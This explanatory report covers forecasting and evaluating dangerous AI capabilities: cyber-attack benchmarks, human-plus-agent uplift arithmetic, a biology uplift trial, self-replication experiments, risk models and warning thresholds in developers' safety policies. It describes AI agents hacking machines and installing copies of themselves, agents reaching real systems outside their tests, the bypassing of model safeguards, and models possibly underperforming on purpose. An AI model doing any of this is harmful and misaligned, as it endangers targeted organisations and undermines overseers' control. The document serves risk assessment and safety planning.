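It would be tempting to correct new forecasts by the size of the last error, but the direction of the errors has not been stable. Someone who applied the 65% pace to AISI's February 2026 estimate would have stretched its doubling time for cyber tasks from 4.7 months to 7.2, shortly before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend. The AI Futures Project itself had moved its expected dates later over the course of 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median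 date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. (The group defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.)

The missed forecasts also amount to fewer separate tests than their number suggests, because several involve the same model or benchmark. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack, was one of two that broke AISI's trend, and nearly matched what the expert panel had forecast for the whole year. The most conspicuous overestimates by *AI 2027*, the survey and Vollmer were all on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose ceiling was probably lower than any of them assumed.

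Forecasts of cyber ability have erred more consistently, mostly by predicting too little progress. The survey and the fitted curve both underestimated 2025 scores on Cybench, before Mythos Preview existed. Newer models also outpaced both of AISI's trends for cyber tasks, which AISI had not offered as predictions. Because these cases involve different tests, methods and models, an evaluator has some reason to think a date from a cyber trend is more likely to be too late than too early. The constant step-success formula erred the other way, predicting more finished runs of the 32-step attack than AISI saw.

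## From finishing a test to causing harm

An evaluator can correctly forecast when an AI system will complete the whole test and still misjudge the danger. They may overestimate it because real targets are usually harder to attack than simulated ones, or underestimate it because an attacker can do harm with an agent that never finishes the test.

### What the simulated networks leave out

When Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack on a company network, the AI Security Institute (AISI) explained why its test networks are easier targets than real ones. They have no active defenders and lack common defensive tools. An agent faces no penalty for setting off a security alert, and it starts with network access and explicit instructions to attack. AISI therefore concluded that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once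 someone has gained access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

A small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of its 10 runs. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the model would escape detection about 19% of the time (0.95^32), and its probability of completing the attack would fall from 60% to about 12%. The completion probability would be 31% with a 2% chance of detection per step, and only 2% with a 10% chance. An evaluator who has tested the model only on an undefended network can't tell which of these figures is closest.

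The calculation also assumes that the agent would behave the same way on a defended network. An agent that faces no penalty for alerts has no reason to avoid them. If its instructions told it to stay hidden, it might set off fewer alerts but also finish less often. Evaluators could get some evidence about this by running ordinary monitoring software on the simulated network and counting the alerts, even if nobody responds to them. In April 2026, AISI planned to build networks with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. The hardened network that OpenAI's models later solved still had no human defenders.

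Starting with access to the network makes the test easier than an attack from scratch, but this matters less than it seems because a real attacker may already have a stolen password or help from an employee.

Safeguards also reduce the risk, but some are much harder to bypass than others. AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get one to answer requests about biological misuse and more than seven hours for the other. Strong safeguards therefore mainly limit how many people can use a dangerous ability. They also matter less when nobody intends an attack, as when some agents reached real systems outside their tests in 2026.

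### What Mythos Preview did with real software

Some evidence comes from real-world software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview up to June. It separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software and building an exploit that uses it.

The improvement in building exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Mythos Preview made big gains both on ExploitGym, which switches off standard security protections, and on ExploitBench, which is more realistic because it leaves them on.

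It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding weaknesses. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software. Much of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily checked software library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which weaknesses matter.

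None of these figures is a count of successful attacks. The organisations were searching their own software, and attackers can no longer use the weaknesses that those organisations fix. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so the absence of a wave of attacks is only weak evidence that the model is harmless. Epoch AI expects that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix weaknesses much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The harm would therefore depend partly on how quickly companies install updates, which tests of the model cannot measure.

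### When a person supplies the missing step

Partial completion can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose an attack has ten steps in a fixed order. An agent passes nine of them 95% of the time but passes step 7 only 1% of the time. A moderately skilled person can do step 7 60% of the time, but each of the others only half the time. (The numbers are invented.)

| Who attempts the attack | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
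|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.95^9 × 0.01 | 0.6% |
| Person alone | 0.5^9 × 0.6 | 0.1% |
| Agent, with the person doing step 7 | 0.95^9 × 0.6 | 38% |

The agent completes about five steps per run on average, and ten runs would probably include no success. An evaluator who reported only those results would miss that the agent and the person together are about 60 times as likely to finish as the agent alone, and more than 300 times as likely as the person alone.

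The 38% figure depends on a 95% success rate at each of the three steps after the bottleneck, which the agent almost never reaches in ordinary runs. If that rate were 50%, the person and the agent together would finish only 6% of the time. The evaluator can measure these success rates by starting the agent from a prepared state after step 7. The handover could also fail, because the person has to notice where the agent got stuck and leave the system in a state the agent can continue from.

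When an agent can do all but one step of an attack, the risk it adds depends on how many people can do the missing step. If that step requires a rare expert, the expert might have managed most of the attack anyway. If it only requires a convincing phone call, the agent could make the attack possible for many people who could not have done it before. When evaluators find a bottleneck, they should therefore also ask people with different levels of skill to attempt that step.

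### Damage before the last step

AISI's 32-step attack ends with full control of the network, but many attackers want less. Someone who wants customer records can stop as soon as the agent finds them. Suppose the agent reaches the records but gets no further in 55% of attempts, and takes over the whole network in another 5%. Stealing the records costs the company $1 million, and a full takeover costs $5 million, including the loss of the records. The expected damage per attempt is then 55% × $1 million plus 5% × $5 million, or $800,000. More than two-thirds of that comes from attempts that would count as failures on a pass-or-fail test.

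A failed attempt can still do damage the attacker did not want, such as crashing a server that a hospital needs. An attacker may also try many times, which raises the chance of at least one success unless an early failure alerts the target.

To estimate these risks, evaluators can mark the points in a task where harm would begin and report how often runs reach each one. They need to mark these points before testing, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that the point an agent reached was harmless.

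### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers in biology have directly tested whether help with individual steps leads to success at a whole task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They had goals but no instructions for reaching them.

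Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
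|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

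(For most tasks, the percentages follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.)

Only 4 people with AI and 5 without it completed the core tasks. The interval is wide enough to include both a large reduction and a more than twofold increase, so this result alone does not show whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

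The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any benefit. For the three core tasks together, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32, compared with the 2.9 (1.42^3) that would result if the benefit multiplied across them. The ratio is lower probably because people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the others, and because AI brought no visible gain in assembling DNA.

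The results by step look much more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the liquid-measuring test into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on all of them except the last step of assembling DNA. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

But 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems. Everyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through the whole task. At least seven of the steps also required no correct work. Participants passed four of them just by starting a task and three by asking for materials, even the wrong ones. In the DNA task, the AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

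In that task, 22 people in the AI group and 18 in the internet group reached the researchers' milestone of at least one nearly correct piece of DNA. Of these, 12 in the AI group and 14 in the internet group finished the task. AI may have helped people reach the milestone without helping them get past it, although the numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

In the virus production task, 10 people in the AI group met the milestone but 14 met the final criterion, so at least four succeeded without passing the supposed halfway point. The milestone measured how many cells had taken up the DNA, while the final criterion measured the amount of virus. The researchers had also lowered the threshold for the final criterion after the trial, before they knew which participants had used AI. A forecaster who treated the milestone as a necessary step would have ruled out some successes.

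Multiplying success rates for separate tasks would also have given the wrong answer. Participants could try to produce the virus only after succeeding with cells, so the simplest estimate of the share who completed all the core tasks is the success rate for DNA times the rate for virus production. That gives 2.8% with AI and 2.2% without, but the actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. The estimates are too low because the same people tended to succeed at both tasks.

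Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. They overestimated both the participants' chances and the benefit of AI. Knowledge tests would have encouraged the same mistake. In AISI's tests, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about fixing failed experiments, but carrying out a procedure also requires practical skills. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

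The trial may understate the risk today, because later models are better and a determined person could work longer than eight weeks. Someone with laboratory training might also benefit more, because they could recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Using AI more did not make participants in the trial more likely to succeed at growing cells, but AISI reports that in its studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. The trial also makes the work look easier than it would be, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some tasks.

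### From component skills to self-replication

AISI's tests of self-replication show that success at separate skills can differ from success at a complete attempt. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 tasks from RepliBench, the benchmark AISI uses for these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. The tasks were simplified, and a real attempt would also have to go unnoticed.

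The tasks cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining computing power, installing the model on it, and keeping the model running. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first two stages and 30% at each of the last two. Its average success rate is 60%, but its chance of completing all four is only 7%, before accounting for the chance that it is detected.

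Researchers have since tested whole attempts. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent breaks into another machine and installs a working copy of itself, which then tries to do the same to the next machine. The researchers had deliberately made the target machines vulnerable. Success was uncommon from the second machine onwards, at 9% for the second copy and 6% for the third. The 6% excludes runs in which the model refused, so the rate across all runs was lower.

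A low success rate per attempt does not necessarily prevent an agent from spreading. At 9% per attempt, a copy that could make twelve attempts on equally vulnerable machines would produce slightly more than one new copy on average, enough for the number of copies to grow. In practice, defenders might notice the failed attempts. Each new copy also runs on the compromised machine, which must have enough computing power for the model, and many ordinary web servers don't.

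In the same experiment, the agent sometimes skipped part of the task. In most successful runs it copied the weights from the machine it was running on, but in some it worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded it instead. A low score at stealing weights would therefore be little reassurance if the model is publicly available.

### Turning a benchmark score into an estimate of harm

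Quantitative risk models try to combine all these factors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt methods from industries such as nuclear power. For an attack scenario, the basic formula is:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $4 million a year. If AI raises these numbers to 80 groups, ten attempts, 3% and $1.2 million, the expected damage rises to $28.8 million, about seven times as much, although the chance of success rises by only half. An evaluator who measured only the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

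Murray and colleagues choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. They divide each scenario into steps and estimate the risk without AI from past incidents and expert opinion. They multiply the steps' probabilities if the attacker needs every step. If either of two routes would do, they calculate the chance that at least one works. For two independent routes with success rates of 30% and 20%, that chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Including several routes reduces the error that the milestone method makes when it counts only one.

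To add the effect of AI, the researchers choose a benchmark for each step and rank its tasks by difficulty. They then ask experts to imagine that a given task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. The experts answer for about five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range. They then discuss and revise their answers. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to calculate a range for the total harm.

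*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine cyber scenarios, using scores on the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. The results indicate that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets attackers reach more targets, in ways that vary by scenario.

Estimates of how benchmark results translate into harm rely mostly on expert judgement. Solving a hacking puzzle does not show how much a model would help a criminal group, so the experts have to guess what else such a model could do. In one check, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that experts can spot implausible numbers, but the check involved only one person and doesn't show that the other nine estimates were right.

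Estimating a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also used AI models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups. In a comparison on the same scenario, the simulated experts gave much lower estimates than the human experts of how useful a model able to solve all of Cybench would be to attackers.

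Several simplifications make the estimated risk too low. The models leave out routes that the researchers did not think of, and they probably underestimate rare but extremely costly attacks. They also assume that the number of attackers does not depend on the chance of success, although more people would presumably try an attack that often worked. If poor elicitation makes the benchmark scores understate what a model can do, every scenario based on them will also understate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they included it explicitly.

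Benchmarks can also become too easy. The method requires tests on which the best models score well below the maximum, so that a better model can score higher. But Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview has almost reached the maximum score on Cybench, months after the two papers appeared. A risk estimate based on Cybench would be about the same for Mythos Preview as for any stronger model.

Some of the predictions can be checked against real attacks. In one scenario, once models solve nearly all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more ransomware attacks in which it locks a victim's data and threatens to publish it. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. If no increase appears, that would count against the estimates, but an increase would be harder to interpret because attackers' methods and the models available to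 them are changing at the same time.

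## Setting a warning level below full completion

A developer that starts building safeguards only when an agent first finishes a dangerous task may start too late. Securing a model against theft and making it refuse dangerous requests can take weeks or months, and employees may be using the model in the meantime. Governments may have even less time, because they often learn of a model's abilities later and have no say in its release date. Evaluators can therefore set a *warning level*, a result well short of full completion at which the developer or government has to act.

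### Calculating the margin

Suppose a developer decides that a 50% time horizon of 20 hours on cyber tasks, about the length of AISI's 32-step attack, would be dangerous. A shorter horizon measured today may not be reassuring, because better models may appear before the next test and users may get more out of a model than the evaluator did. The margin has to cover both:

margin = 2^(months between tests / doubling time in months) × elicitation gain

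The warning level is the dangerous horizon divided by a margin that allows for growth between tests and for better elicitation. With three months between tests and a doubling time of four months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, before the next test. If better elicitation could also multiply the horizon by seven, as a larger token budget did in AISI's cyber tests, the combined margin is about 12. For a dangerous horizon of 20 hours, the warning level is about 1 hour 40 minutes.

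The table shows how the answer changes with slower progress or a smaller elicitation gain. The last column gives each warning level as a number of steps in a 32-step, 20-hour attack, assuming that every step takes the same time and is equally likely to succeed.

| Doubling time | Elicitation gain | Margin | Warning level | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 | 11.8 | 1.7 hours | 3.4 |
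| 8 months | 7 | 9.1 | 2.2 hours | 4.6 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 | 5.9 hours | 11.9 |
| 8 months | 2 | 2.6 | 7.7 hours | 14.4 |

The elicitation gain affects the margin far more than the doubling time does. Testing every month instead of every three months would lower the margin only from 11.8 to 8.3. A developer can lower it further by testing with a stronger setup, since the margin then has to cover only the remaining gain. An evaluator who already uses 50 million tokens should not add the sevenfold gain again.

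The formula leaves no time to build safeguards. If an agent scores just below 1 hour 42 minutes today, the best models could reach 20 hours with strong elicitation by the next test, when the developer would get its first warning. To leave time to respond, the developer has to add the months it needs to the months between tests. If safeguards take three months to build, the margin rises to 2^(6/4) × 7, or about 20, and the warning level falls to one hour.

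AISI's results on the 32-step attack give a rough check of these levels. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in February 2026, above all four levels in the table, so any of them would have given a warning about two months before Claude Mythos Preview first finished the attack. With no allowance for elicitation, the warning level would have been 18.6 steps, which Opus 4.6 did not reach. But this check can't show how many false alarms the lower levels would have caused. Agents were also more reliable early in the attack than the conversion assumes, so a step count can trigger a warning while the agent is still far from passing the later steps.

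In 2024, METR proposed a measure suited to such margins. It sorted tasks into levels, with tasks at each level taking people four times as long as those at the level below, and added up an agent's average success rates across the levels. A twelvefold margin is therefore always about 1.8 levels, whether the tasks take minutes or days. METR also proposed adjusting the measured score for better elicitation and further training before comparing it with a threshold. It tentatively suggested that an agent with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, but leading models have long since passed one hour.

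### What developers' policies require

None of the three leading American developers' policies sets a numerical margin like this one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, comes closest to the reasoning behind it. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without protective measures could contribute to severe harm. The company uses what it calls early warning evaluations to test how close a model is to these levels, and sets "alert thresholds" slightly below them. An alert should come if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, the possibility that the formula's growth term covers. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds.

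To allow for elicitation, Google DeepMind tries to test models with the tools and computing power that others are likely to give them. It makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect anyone else to put in much more effort than it does. It can therefore also judge that risk from how much AI has sped up its own work. In the formula, this means assuming an elicitation gain close to one.

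The first version of the framework, from 2024, had a more specific testing schedule. Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Anthropic dropped a similar rule, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The original policy included a sixfold buffer and a test every three months. The company removed the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve the tests. Both objections are reasonable, but without a fixed number, outsiders find it harder to tell whether the company has left itself enough time.

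Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, requires a risk report on its models every three to six months, with extra analyses in between for models that are significantly more capable or risky. If a developer tested only every six months, a four-month doubling time and a sevenfold gain would require a 20-fold margin. Anthropic applies some thresholds as a precaution, such as the one for sabotage by AI systems, which covers any system that could plausibly commit sabotage, even if nobody has shown that it can. The company says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding protections for automated AI research, but it has not yet done so.

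OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each type of risk. Models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. For AI that improves itself, OpenAI describes High as an earlier milestone by which it must have made significant progress in preparing for Critical. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, the framework allows evaluators to use a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

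*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that company frameworks like these also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent.

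On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. By OpenAI's own assessment, the warning was correct. The company also judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, 25 days after the first announcement, and released the model two days later.

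The warning also came late, because Astra probably already had the capability when OpenAI announced it. Treating a model as dangerous when tests can't rule out the danger protects against uncertainty about that model, whereas an alert threshold is meant to warn of a future one. OpenAI had an earlier warning in February, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It then strengthened its safeguards with each launch, which may help explain why it needed less than a month in August.

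The case also shows that a warning test can stop being useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer vulnerabilities. Evaluators need replacement tests ready before models reach top scores on the old ones.

### What false alarms and missed warnings cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the expense and delay involved in acting on a warning. Stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to research, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Not all of this was due to the warning about Astra, because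 OpenAI was also responding to the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

Restrictions also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that this includes defensive cybersecurity. Such restrictions may be justified when the danger is real, but after a false alarm, defenders lose a useful tool for no benefit and may take the next warning less seriously.

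A missed warning leaves the developer with a dangerous model and unfinished safeguards. The developer may have to halt work abruptly or continue without adequate safeguards. If it has already published the model's weights, it can't recall them. Finishing the safeguards could take especially long for a developer that hasn't yet decided which ones it needs. Google DeepMind, for example, says it may choose specific measures only when a model reaches the relevant capability level.

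An error in the assumed elicitation gain can make the warning come too early or too late. Suppose the doubling time is four months and the developer assumes a sevenfold gain when the true gain is twofold. The best models will then reach the dangerous horizon about ten months after crossing the warning level, instead of the intended three, so the developer may take precautions seven months earlier than necessary. If the developer assumes a twofold gain when the true gain is sevenfold, the models will pass the dangerous horizon about four months before crossing the warning level. The developer may not detect that crossing until the next test, up to three months later.

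The developer should decide which error to risk by comparing the losses from each. If a missed warning causes a loss of M and a false alarm causes a loss of F, acting has the lower expected loss when the probability of danger is above F/(F + M). If a missed warning is 20 times as bad, the developer should act at any probability above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

### How low should the warning level be?

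The main argument for a low warning level is that a delayed model can still be released later, but a successful attack on a hospital or the release of a dangerous virus can't be undone. Cyber forecasts have also been too late more often than too early, and an attacker who can do the step an agent can't may cause harm long before the agent can finish the task alone. Acting on a warning need not be expensive at first, because the developer can begin by running better tests.

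However, evaluators who combine several cautious assumptions can set the warning level too low to be useful. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. Multiplying the twelvefold margin by that factor would put the warning level for a 20-hour horizon at about 18 minutes. Leading models passed that level long ago, so the warning would always be on and couldn't show when the danger had grown.

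Loss of trust can also cancel the benefit of an earlier warning. Suppose a low level gives timely warning of 95% of dangerous models, and a high level 80%. If frequent false alarms mean that people act on 70% of warnings at the low level, compared with 95% at the high level, they act in time on 67% of dangerous models with the low level and 76% with the high level.

Anthropic raises another objection to one company taking costly precautions alone. If a careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses influence over safety. This objection is about how to respond to a warning, not whether to get one early. A company that would gain from continuing also has an incentive to find the objection persuasive.

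Much of the disagreement goes away if different levels trigger different responses. At the low level, the developer could test more often, improve elicitation and start building safeguards. It would restrict or pause the model only at a higher level, using what it had learned. Anthropic adopted a version of this in 2024, when it changed its threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that triggered further tests and faster preparation instead of automatic restrictions.

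For example, an agent that crosses the 1.7-hour level might have a horizon of 6 hours when the developer tests it with a much larger budget. If the developer then expects better elicitation to add at most another 50%, the margin falls to 2^(3/4) × 1.5, or 2.5, and the level for costly action is 7.9 hours. The agent is still below that level, but at a four-month doubling time the best models would reach it in less than two months, so the developer should not wait three months for the next test.

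The weakness of this approach is that a developer under commercial pressure can keep finding reasons to move the higher level. Google DeepMind allows itself to change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is a sensible way to handle a false alarm, but the company decides whether the alarm was false. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a Substack newsletter, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Developers could reduce the problem by stating before the test what evidence would justify moving a threshold and letting an outside evaluator check whether they have it.
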